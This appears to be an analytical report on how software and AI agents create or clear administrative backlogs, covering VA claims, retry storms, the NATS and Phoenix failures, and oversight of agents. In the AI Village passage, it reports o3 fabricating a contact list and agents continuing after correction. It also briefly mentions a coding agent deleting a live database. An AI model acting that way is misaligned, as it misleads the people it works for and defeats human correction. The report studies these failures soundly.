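### Did the errors come back?

Appeals and repeat claims offer a test that depends less on VA's checklist. A veteran who disagrees with a decision can request a higher-level review, in which a senior employee looks at the same evidence again, file a supplemental claim with new evidence, or go to the Board of Veterans' Appeals and from there to a federal court. The count of days restarts with each attempt, so the 81-day average excludes time the veteran spent on earlier ones.

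Some work has clearly moved to the review stage. Katz reports that the number of pending higher-level reviews has doubled since January 2025, and that the share of claims VA denies has risen from 35% to 39%. Devlin told Congress that the number of appeals had risen but the rate had stayed at about 11%. VA completed claims at about the same pace in both years, so a steady appeal rate would not by itself double the queue for reviews. Either more veterans are choosing higher-level reviews or VA is taking longer to finish them.

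Devlin also disputed that denials had risen much and said the remaining old claims were more complex, according to *Faster, Better, or Both?*, The Nimitz Group's summary of the hearing. That is plausible for a period when VA was clearing its oldest claims. If their complexity is the whole explanation, the denial rate should fall back now that few of them are left.

Critics also point to the record number of appeals that reached the federal court in fiscal year 2025, but most of those cases must have begun well before the speed-up. One veteran told The War Horse that he filed a claim in 2022, received three denials and won at the Board only in late 2025. The court usually finds fault with the decisions it reviews and sends about 80% of them back. In *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, says that share is in line with longstanding patterns.

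Repeat claims are harder to interpret because some correct a bad decision, while others follow a change in the law or add evidence the veteran did not have before. Lawyers also generally cannot join a case until after the first decision, so some of the work of building a claim happens on the second attempt. CCK Law counts 685,669 supplemental claims in fiscal year 2025, up from 50,102 in 2019, when this route was new. About half won at least something. The 2025 figure equals almost a quarter of the claims VA completed that year, so Devlin's 11% must leave many of them out.

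These figures allow a rough test of whether the gain is real. The average claim now takes 60 days less. If an extra share e of claims come back, and each takes R more days to put right, the average veteran is no better off once

e × R > 60

If all the additional denials, four in every 100 claims, were wrong and each took a year to correct, they would add about 15 days to the average wait, leaving 45 days of the 60-day reduction. Appeals would cancel those 45 days only if the 11% who appeal each waited about 400 days longer than before. Repeat claims that take 81 days each could cancel the whole reduction only if VA received 74 more of them for every 100 claims than before. Nothing in the published figures suggests increases that large. Most of the reduction therefore seems to be real, although a wrongly denied veteran in this example would wait 446 days.

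The test does not count people who give up. A veteran who accepts a wrong denial leaves every queue without making VA's average worse. Software can also remove people from a queue by mistake. U.S. Medicine reports that VA is preparing to settle a lawsuit over an older computer system that closed appeals without a decision and without telling the veterans. VA could reopen as many as 90,000 appeals dating from 1995 to 2025.

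### Why the waits went in opposite directions

WISeR added an approval step that most patients had not faced, so even very fast software could not make their wait shorter than before. VA's tool speeds up a step that every claim already went through and that took most of the time. A fair test of the AI in WISeR would compare it with manual prior authorisation, not with the earlier system.

The programmes also differed in how much staff time was available to support the software. VA introduced its tool for a few conditions at first, and its claims processors could still search the file themselves when the tool missed something. VA had also hired thousands of people and required overtime. WISeR began in six states at once, on a date that at least one company had said was too early, and every refusal needed a clinician.

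When a claims processor notices a mistake by VA's tool, VA staff lose time, which gives VA a reason to fix the tool. If a WISeR company answers late or wrongly refuses a request, the patient and the hospital bear most of the consequences. The company risks a small part of its fee and may save money by employing fewer clinicians. VA has a similarly weak incentive to fix mistakes that nobody notices, because a veteran who does not appeal creates no further work for it.

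## Why does one stoppage spread, and why does it outlast its cause?

A backlog can last much longer than the fault that started it, often because the organisation has little spare capacity. Suppose an office that uses software runs at 90% utilisation, and the software fails for a week. Staff switch to the *manual fallback*, doing the work by hand, and complete 10% of what the office could normally handle. The unfinished work amounts to 80% of a normal week's capacity. Once the software is running again, the office has only 10% of its capacity free for old cases, so it needs eight weeks to catch up.

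That backlog shrinks every week, but some backlogs create so much extra work that they stop shrinking, even after the original fault is gone. Computer scientists call this a *metastable failure*.

### From a brief overload to a lasting one

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes failures that outlast their causes in large computer systems, using simplified examples from Facebook. A system is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but might not recover from a temporary overload. A trigger, such as a surge of requests or a faulty update, overloads the system, and a feedback loop called the sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has ended.

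Companies accept this risk because a vulnerable system is cheaper to run. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. An office takes a similar risk when it lets software settle 90% of cases and keeps only enough staff for the rest.

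### A retry storm, step by step

The most familiar kind of metastable failure is a *retry storm*. When a program sends a request to a server and gets no answer within a set time (the timeout), it usually sends the request again. This helps if the network lost the first request, but if the server is overloaded, it adds to the load.

In a talk on their study, Huang and colleagues gave the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another task on the machine temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. A queue forms, and soon requests wait longer than the timeout. Programs send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400 a second. When the other task finishes, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. The queue stays long, so requests keep timing out and programs keep repeating them.

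The server stays fully busy, but many of its responses arrive after the sender has stopped waiting, so measuring only its workload would not show the problem.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that engineers cannot easily find these weaknesses by testing, because there are too many combinations of settings to try. Mathematical models can narrow the search. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues modelled a server that handles 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and up to three retries. In their simulation, the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal. The queue was still full ten minutes later.

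The trouble starts when the queue is long enough for requests to time out. At 10 requests a second, the server takes nine seconds to clear a queue of 90, so a request that joins a longer queue will usually time out before the server reaches it. With three retries, the server may receive each request four times, which could turn 9.5 requests a second into 38. The paper's estimates of the tipping point range from about 65 to 100 queued requests.

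Without retries, the same server would clear a queue of 100 requests in about 200 seconds, because it can handle half a request a second more than it receives. Standard queueing models, including Bartolucci and Vivo's, cannot predict a metastable failure because their arrival rates do not depend on the length of the queue.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom. In their model, a server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, and a program resends any request still unanswered after four steps. Once the queue exceeds 140 requests, or four steps' work, the program resends every request at least once, and the load rises to 60 or more per step. The server then uses some of its capacity to process repeats of requests it has already answered.

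The sender repeats a request because it has received no answer, and the server handles messages in the order they arrive. Each behaviour is sensible given the information available to that part of the system, but together they cause the failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the failure can disappear, with no change in load or capacity, if the server handles original requests before repeats. They also describe a failure at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling without any lasting overload.

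### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies to find out how common metastable failures are. They identified 21 likely cases and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade fitted the pattern. One of these, in December 2021, lasted over nine hours and disrupted airlines and payment systems.

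Retries kept the failure going in more than half of the public cases. Engineers' mistakes and hidden software faults triggered about 45% of the failures, and surges in load triggered about 35%. Where the reports gave a duration, failures most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to restrict or discard requests to end the failure.

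The study gives good reason to think the pattern is real and serious, but it can't show what share of all failures are metastable. Companies usually publish reports only about severe outages, and the reports often left out details, so some of the 21 cases are only plausibly metastable. Huang and colleagues also looked for heavy cuts in load as a sign of metastable failure, so the 55% partly reflects how they chose the cases.

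### The same loop in an office

In an office, repeat calls and duplicate applications can have the same effect as retries. Suppose a fraud check sends an office 1,000 flags a week. Each flag takes an hour to review, and staff have 600 hours a week. Everyone waiting at the start of a week calls once that week. Each call takes ten minutes, and staff answer calls before reviewing cases.

| Week | Hours spent on calls | Cases finished | Backlog at end of week |
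|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 67 | 533 | 867 |
| 3 | 144 | 456 | 1,411 |
| 4 | 235 | 365 | 2,046 |
| 5 | 341 | 259 | 2,787 |
| 6 | 465 | 135 | 3,652 |
| 7 | 600 | 0 | 4,652 |

If b people are waiting, their calls take b/6 staff hours a week, which leaves 600 − b/6 hours for cases. At 3,600 people, no time is left for cases. The backlog passes that number in the sixth week. If the office then turns off the fraud check, no new flags arrive, but the 3,652 people already waiting call every week and use up all the staff time, so the backlog doesn't shrink.

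How long the backlog lasts depends heavily on when the office turns off the check. If it had done so a week earlier, with 2,787 cases waiting, it would have cleared them in about ten weeks. Without any calls, it would have needed less than five weeks.

This office was overloaded from the start because it had 1,000 hours of work and only 600 hours to do it in. The loop is more dangerous in an office that normally copes. Suppose the office usually receives 500 flags a week, which leaves 100 hours spare. Calls from 600 people would use up those 100 hours, so the backlog shrinks if it is below 600 and grows if it is above.

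One week with 1,000 flags leaves a backlog of 400, which the office clears in eight weeks. Two such weeks leave 867, and the backlog then keeps growing even though flags have returned to 500 a week. In the sixteenth week after the surge, it passes 3,600 and all work on cases stops. A manager who tracked only new flags would have thought the problem had ended months earlier.

### How far the comparison holds

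Extending the idea from servers to offices relies on analogy. The analogy has some support from the software engineer Brooker (2021), who thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated the idea's novelty because people in health care, operations research and control systems already knew of similar problems. But that does not show that phone calls can keep a benefits office permanently overloaded.

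People also behave differently from programs. Many will not call every week, and some give up. If people called at the highest weekly rate HMRC recorded, about one call for every five open enquiries, the tipping point in the example would be a little over 3,000 cases instead of 600. A call can also settle a case, whereas a retry gives the server no new information.

Offices can also leave most calls unanswered, as California's EDD did in 2020. That limits the feedback loop because unanswered calls take up no staff time, but callers who get no help may apply again. Processing a duplicate application can take staff longer than answering a call, and it repeats work just as a server does when it answers the same request twice.

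To test the analogy, an organisation would need weekly counts of new, finished and open cases and of repeat contacts, along with the staff hours spent on each kind of work. The most informative period would be just after a surge, once new cases have dropped below capacity. If staff finish as many cases as they did before the surge, the backlog is only slow to clear. If they finish fewer because calls and duplicates take up their time, the backlog is slowing its own clearance, and large backlogs should persist or grow while small ones in the same office clear. If output stays low even though staff spend little time on repeat contact, the more likely causes are harder cases or the loss of experienced people.

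### One flight plan stops two systems

A stoppage can also persist because its cause remains. At 8:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software that prepares flight data for British air traffic controllers received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Both the main system and its backup stopped within about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by four outside experts, explains what happened.

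The software had to find the point where the flight would leave British airspace. After rejecting two other points, it chose DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France, because DVL was also in the airline's original plan. But in that plan the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The flight therefore seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The software shut itself down, as designed, to keep wrong data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and shut down too.

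NATS, the company that runs the service, had put the two systems in separate rooms with separate power supplies, which protects well against hardware failures. If each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given day, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance that both break down that day is one in a million. But the second machine adds no protection against a fault in software that both machines run.

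Restarting the systems did not help because a separate message system kept the plan at the front of its queue until the software confirmed processing it, and resent the plan whenever engineers restored the connection. This resembled a retry storm, but one message was enough to cause it, and a lighter load would have made no difference. Once engineers knew they had to move the plan out of the queue, they fixed the fault quickly.

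They took a long time to find that out. The engineer with the detailed knowledge to restart the system was on call at home because of the holiday, and arrived more than three hours after the failure. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, joined after about four hours and, by its own estimate, found the solution within 30 minutes. NATS's engineers knew each system well, but the manufacturer's engineers better understood how the two worked together. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped.

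NATS defended the decision to let one plan stop everything, saying that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and that the error prevented it from passing the plan to a person. The failure caused no reported safety incidents, so in that sense the shutdown did protect the public. But tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent this plan to staff and carried on with the others. A 2021 rewrite had left out the check that made this possible, and NATS had not known that the check existed.

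### Sixty flight plans an hour

While the software was down, NATS staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, whereas the software typically handled about 800 in a busy hour. Entering one busy hour's plans by hand would take more than 13 hours. The main control centre had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans the software rejected.

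The controllers' system held flight data for the next four hours, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. Staff therefore spent most of their time updating flights already in the air. NATS estimated that after about two hours, there would be too many changes to keep up with by hand, however much data the system had stored. Airlines also responded to the disruption by looking for other routes and departure times, which added to the manual work much as retries add to a server's load.

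NATS had to cut flights to the number staff could handle. At 11:00 it limited traffic across British airspace to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 the limit was 30. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

The failure then spread to other organisations. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and some crews had reached the limit of their working hours. Hotels near airports and the remaining flights filled up. If flights are usually 90% full, rebooking the passengers from one cancelled flight takes the spare seats on nine others. Some travellers did not get home until the end of the week. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who were delayed by more than three hours.

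NATS calculated that a larger manual fallback, with about 200 more staff working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could match 80% of the software's capacity. The extra staff would cost £10.75 million a year and make more data-entry errors. The panel estimated the total cost of the 2023 failure at £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff could prevent all of that loss, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that the expense was not justified and recommended that NATS look for smaller improvements.

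That conclusion seems right for the full 200 staff. There is a stronger case for having an engineer on site during busy periods, because a faster diagnosis would have ended the failure before the stored flight data ran out. NATS estimated that having one always available at both its main centres would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, but the panel thought summer cover alone would cost less and might be worthwhile.

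### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Canadian government replaced its pay software and most of its pay staff in the same reform. Forty-six departments and agencies had handled their own employees' pay until the government moved this work to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. In 2016, it introduced new software called Phoenix. *Modernizing the Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2026) reports that the government eliminated about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. The new centre had 550 positions, 460 of them for advisers.

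The plan could work only if Phoenix and the central office saved more than 60% of the advisers' time. But the software could not handle some of the government's complicated pay rules without manual workarounds. Employees immediately began to be paid too much, too little or nothing. The government had just cut the number of advisers, and it now needed more of them than before to correct the errors.

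Staying on the old system would have been risky because it was 40 years old and failing, and many advisers were already leaving. In Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), deputy minister Arianne Reza blamed Phoenix's failure on underestimating how hard it would be to change the software and the organisation of the work at the same time. Keeping more of the advisers until Phoenix worked would have given the government a manual fallback.

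The department says the number of pay transactions waiting has fallen by 412,000, or 65%, since January 2018. Its figures imply a peak of roughly 620,000 to 630,000.

| Date | Transactions waiting | More than a year old |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | About 620,000–630,000 | Not given |
| April 2025 | 327,000 | 161,000 |
| September 2025 | 287,000 | 136,000 |
| December 2025 | 238,000 | 111,000 |
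| March 2026 | 206,000 | 92,000 |

About a third of the transactions waiting in March 2026 were still within the department's time limits. But 92,000 were more than a year old, ten years after the launch. The department had aimed to have none that old by that month.

The auditors counted 233,653 late transactions at the end of September 2025, affecting more than 133,000 employees. The department's own figures for that month show about 186,000 outside its time limits. When the department measures processing time, it leaves out checking advisers' work and waiting for documents from other departments. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada points out that this "stop-the-clock" method hides delays from managers, even though employees still experience them.

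### Why the pay backlog has lasted ten years

Late pay transactions create more work, which is the main feature of a metastable failure. The auditors found that transactions become more complicated and take longer to process when they are late. For example, if the pay centre learns late that someone has gone on unpaid leave, it may overpay them for weeks and then have to recover the money. Public Services and Procurement Canada attributes about 70% of overpayments to information that staff entered or processed late.

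Still, Phoenix does not fit the definition well. The original causes remain, since the government still uses the software and has made little progress in simplifying its pay rules. The backlog has shrunk as the department hired and trained more advisers and automated some of the work, so any feedback loop was too weak to keep the backlog at its peak.

Limited spare capacity explains much of the slow recovery. Over the twelve monthly reporting periods to March 2026, the pay centre received about 1.37 million transactions and completed about 1.49 million, of which 23% were automated. New work therefore equalled 92% of its output, leaving 8% to reduce the backlog. The department also has to keep newer cases from reaching the one-year mark. By the end of 2025 it had closed 72% of the 102,600 year-old cases on its target list, or about 74,000, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's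 *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. But the number of year-old cases had fallen by only 50,000 since April, so roughly 24,000 others must have passed the one-year mark in the meantime.

At that rate of output, an 8% increase in new transactions would stop the backlog shrinking, and job cuts could cause such an increase. The government plans to cut about 40,000 public service jobs from the 2023–24 peak of 368,000, and each departure can involve severance, unused leave and pension payments. In CFJC Today's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch*, union leader Sean O'Reilly fears that the surge will overwhelm the system. The government has extended 800 temporary contracts to help with the extra work, according to HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts to brace for wave of public service*. A smaller public service should eventually produce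 fewer pay changes, but the departures will add work first.

The government plans to move every department to a new pay system, Dayforce, by March 2031, three years earlier than it first planned. This would shorten the period when it must run two systems, but it also leaves less time to clear the backlog. Any remaining errors could carry over into Dayforce.

### When the people who know the system leave

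Both organisations relied on a fallback that could handle much less than the normal workload. NATS could enter about 7.5% of a busy hour's flight plans by hand. The Canadian pay centre opened with 38 adviser positions for every 100 the government had eliminated. These levels were adequate only if the software worked, because managers had set them for the few cases it would not handle.

Neither organisation had an independent alternative. NATS's backup shared the fault that stopped the main system. In Canada, departments that had once run their own pay offices now depended on the same software and central staff, so a problem with either affected all of them. Separate pay offices are less efficient, but a mistake in one does not stop pay in the others.

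Lost knowledge made both problems harder to fix. New staff do not immediately replace it, because they need training from the same experienced people who are trying to clear the backlog. Staff in an automated process also get little practice at doing the whole job by hand. At NATS's second control centre, staff had terminals for manual entry but no training in entering a full flight plan.

Some of this loss is predictable. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel warned that by 2030, the last people with the expertise to maintain NATS's current flight-data systems will have retired. NATS plans to introduce their replacement that year, but originally expected to do so in the 2000s.

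## What changes when the automated system is an AI agent?

An AI agent chooses its own steps, whereas most of the systems described so far do one fixed thing to each case. Social Security's software, for example, checked phone claims for unusual patterns, and the agency had written down in advance what staff must do when a claim was flagged.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that works in a loop, planning a step, carrying it out, observing the result and planning again. They do not count a language model that drafts a letter on request as an agent, because it has no such loop.

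Suppose a claim for benefits arrives without a payslip. A fixed check would flag it and stop. An agent could search the file, email the employer, ask the claimant for a bank statement and, if the documents disagree, ask a caseworker. This might settle the claim without any staff time, or it might give the employer, the claimant and the caseworker each a new task. An office can estimate the workload from a fixed check using the number of cases and the share the check flags. The workload from an agent is harder to predict because it depends on the steps the agent chooses.

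Few organisations had given agents this much freedom by mid-2026, judging by the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted. Customer-facing agents usually had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook. Agents had more freedom inside companies, where staff or automated tests could check the results. Companies rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, except in software development. Some of the problems below are therefore better supported by theory and experiments than by evidence from real use.

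### More output than people can review

People can review everything that agents produce only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the staff time each one takes, and C is capacity. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses this condition, which amounts to keeping utilisation at or below 100%, to study what happens as the workload grows.

If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the workload always overtakes capacity in the end. The simplest case is a team whose capacity stays the same. After t years, a workload that grows at rate g is (1 + g)^t times its present size. It fills the team's capacity when this equals s, the ratio of capacity to the present workload, so

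t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

A team at 80% utilisation can handle 1.25 times its current workload (s = 1.25). If its workload grows by 30% a year, it runs out of capacity in about ten months. Doubling the staff postpones this by 2.6 years.

Naito concludes that hiring only delays the overload, and that institutions should slow the growth of the workload instead. That is right in the long run, but a busy team may need the delay more than it needs slower growth. In this example, halving the growth rate to 15% postpones the overload by only nine months, much less than doubling the staff does. It would postpone the overload for longer than doubling the staff only if the team started below about 45% utilisation. The model assumes that growth continues at the same rate for years, and Naito describes the condition itself as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

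If an agent has to wait for approval and overloaded reviewers keep checking properly, a backlog forms. But approving takes only a click, and busy reviewers tend to check less, so an overloaded review stage can have no backlog. Reid and colleagues call this drop in checking "oversight saturation", and warn that reviewers may also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes.

Some of the evidence for this comes from people working without AI. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were, on average, less likely to be valid.

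### Many copies, one mistake

An organisation usually runs many copies of the same agent, so a weakness in the model or its instructions affects all of them. If the agents are designed to ask a person for help when unsure, they may all ask at once.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and its AI agents escalate 5% of them, about 50, to staff, who can handle 60 a day. Then the office starts receiving a new version of a form that the agents cannot interpret. A fifth of cases arrive on the new form, and the agents escalate all of these along with 5% of the others, which makes 240 a day. If the office takes five working days to correct the agents' instructions, staff will have 900 cases waiting. They can clear only ten extra cases a day, so they need 90 working days to catch up. The average for the year is still under 54 escalations a day, which looks well within capacity.

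Tests of language models show that their mistakes overlap. Kim and others, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 models and found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers and the models' mistakes were independent and random, they would agree only a third of the time. Copies of one model should overlap more than these different models did. But the study used test questions rather than casework, and its result covers wrong answers, not requests for help.

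Conventional software and people can also share mistakes. The two British air traffic systems stopped on the same flight plan because they ran the same software, and caseworkers who follow the same faulty manual will make the same error. Still, experienced caseworkers might have worked out the new form for themselves, and some would have done so on the first day.

Identical copies also make recovery easier. Once the office in the example has corrected the instructions, it can send the waiting cases through the agents again. About 750 of the 900 are on the new form, and the agents would now escalate only 5% of those. Together with the other 150, that leaves about 190 cases for staff, who could clear them in 19 working days instead of 90. An office whose human caseworkers had misunderstood the form would have to redo those cases by hand.

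### Loops and repeated failures

When a request fails, a conventional program may keep resending it, which can cause a retry storm, whereas an AI agent may try something different each time. If it cannot submit a form, it might email the help desk, open a support ticket and then contact the supplier. Each attempt can create work for a different person, and none of those people can easily tell that the requests have the same cause.

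Agents can also return work to each other. If they return a fifth of tasks each round, a task takes 1.25 rounds on average, which is tolerable. But if two agents each need information that only the other is supposed to provide, they can pass the task back and forth until something stops them.

Reid and colleagues describe four agents that were organising an event in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look it up, that agent created an empty file with the list's name. The others then treated the file as evidence that the list was real. They searched over four days, for more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

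Those were 2025 models in an experiment, and more recent ones may recover better. Wasting the agents' time also did little harm, but in a company, agents looking for a missing list could take up staff time by asking dozens of employees for it. The case also shows that telling an agent it is wrong may not be enough to stop it.

Other studies that Reid and colleagues cite suggest that coordination is a common weakness. In one, about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from agents misunderstanding each other, withholding information or drifting from the task. Barrak tested a chain in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A bad initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. Stopping the first agent may not end the work, because any agents it has started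 can keep running unless the organisation has built in a way to shut them down together.

### When outsiders use agents too

An organisation can limit its own agents, but it has less control over what other people send. AI makes it easier to write an application, an appeal or a complaint, but someone in the organisation still has to read it.

Naito collects several signs that this is already happening. Researchers who adopted language models posted 24% to 89% more preprints (papers released before formal review), depending on their field and background. In 2026 arXiv, the main preprint site for several sciences, limited each person to two submissions a month. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The patent surge covers only one month, which does not establish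 a trend, and the other figures do not separate agents from people who use AI as a writing aid.

Reviewers use AI too. An estimated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. These reviews may help prevent a backlog, but they don't show that anyone has checked the papers. At two other computing conferences in 2025, about one in twenty accepted papers contained at least two references that were probably invented.

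The fullest account of such an inflow comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and a small team check every report of a security flaw. At first, they struggled with AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, some of which described invented functions and crashes. LWN reports that Stenberg added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people answered honestly for only three or four reports. He also banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for security reports because it was receiving too many worthless ones.

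The reports to curl then improved, but their number also grew. Stenberg (2026) dates the change to around March 2026 in *The pressure*. By late May, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg has since written on his blog that false reports have practically disappeared, and that large numbers of good ones are a much harder problem.

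False vulnerability reports are often quick to dismiss, but plausible ones need proper investigation. According to Stenberg's October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer. If the average is six hours, one report a day takes 42 hours a week, more than a full-time job. Some of that time goes on duplicates, because different people run the same tools and report the same flaws.

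HMRC's travel checks created needless work because so many of the flags were wrong. At curl, both V and L rose as the reports became more accurate. Some of the reports are valuable to the team because they describe real security flaws in software that billions of devices use. But the reports rarely include a fix, which leaves much of the work to the team.

Stenberg told the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se, in *New problem*, that countless other projects had seen the same change, which he attributed mainly to better tools. Some projects still receive bad reports and contributions, however. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects suffered most from low-quality AI material, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*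 (Zorz, 2026) reports that many projects cannot simply hire more reviewers because they lack reliable funding for upkeep.

In a benefits office, some of the extra volume would come from people who should have complained before. When California's EDD disqualified claims over paperwork, few people appealed, but most of those who did won. An agent that made appealing easy could double the number of appeals and lengthen the queue even if the agency made no new mistakes, and many of those appeals would be justified.

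### Sending cases to people who tire

If staff cannot review every case, the organisation has to choose which ones they see. In one approach, which researchers call *learning to defer*, software estimates whether the AI or a person is more likely to decide a case correctly and sends it to whichever is. Early versions assumed that people were always available and equally good.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) drop the first assumption in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system, DeCCaF, divides fraud alerts between human analysts and an AI. One model estimates the chance that an alert is real fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. DeCCaF uses these estimates to minimize the expected cost of errors while giving no analyst more alerts than they have time for. Without those limits, it could send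 every alert to the best analyst.

In tests, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts were simulated, so the tests show that the method can exploit differences between analysts like those simulated, but not how much a real fraud team would gain.

The paper also warns against training an AI only for the cases it will normally decide itself. The AI may then be especially bad at the cases it normally passes to staff. If staff are ill or overloaded and the AI has to decide those cases, its errors could rise sharply.

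*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models how reviewers tire. In the simulation, a reviewer becomes slightly more accurate over the first few cases, then less accurate as they do more. The paper's system, FALCON, assigns each case based on both the case itself and how many the reviewer has already done. It may send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally hard one to the AI later in the session.

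On four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative, averaged over different ways of splitting the work between AI and reviewer. When the researchers trained the systems on a known pattern of fatigue, FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 points with a reviewer who stayed sharp to 5 points with one who tired quickly.

The FALCON paper's only human data are one curve from Cowley and Gale's 1997 study of mammogram reading. Over 100 readings in a row, the rate at which radiologists correctly recalled patients fell from 78% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated reviewer this pattern, and FALCON still did better than the alternatives. But the simulation treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session, and there has been no trial with real reviewers.

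Neither system deals with waiting times. Both avoid a backlog by letting the AI decide any case that people do not. Many organisations cannot do that, because their rules reserve some decisions for people. In Medicare's WISeR programme, for example, a clinician must review every refusal. If the reviewers are tired or there are too few of them, the cases have to wait.

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

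There is little public evidence of agents creating backlogs in ordinary offices. Reid and colleagues note that data on agent failures are scarce and that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the failures. The cases that become public tend to be dramatic, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database, while a queue that grows a little each week is much less likely to make the news.

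A dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, is one of the few documented customer-service cases. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bot triaged incoming calls, according to Crozier's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (2025). The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*.

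The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. According to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. By 21 August the bank had reversed the cuts. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, it apologised and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

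The statement did not mention call numbers. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded calls had risen.

The bank's original claim could still be true, since the bot may have removed 2,000 calls a week while other calls increased by more. The contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day, according to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), so the claimed reduction was less than 1% of the total. A small rise in demand would have cancelled it out.

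Removing 2,000 calls a week was also a small saving compared with 45 job cuts. Information Age puts the number of contact centre staff at 2,400. If they shared the calls evenly, 2,000 calls a week would occupy about 14 to 19 people, depending on whether the phones are equally busy at weekends. The bot may have saved more time by sorting the remaining calls, but to justify all 45 cuts, sorting would have had to save more time than removing calls did.

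There is no good evidence that the bot caused the rise in calls, and a bot that sorts calls may not be an agent as Reid and colleagues use the term. The case is better evidence about planning, because the bank decided to cut capacity based on a short-term estimate while a busy period was still under way.

### How agents could shorten the queue

Naito's argument assumes that review capacity grows slowly because people do the reviewing. An organisation can start more copies of an agent within minutes, but may need months or years to train a caseworker. If agents can do the reviewing too, capacity could grow as fast as the workload, and by Naito's mathematics the workload would never overtake it.

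Agents could also avoid much of the work that earlier systems created. HMRC's travel check could only flag a family, which then had to prove its case. A capable agent could check payroll and school records first, settle the obvious cases and ask the remaining families only for the missing information. It could do this at night or during a surge.

If agents settle most cases, staff can keep up as long as

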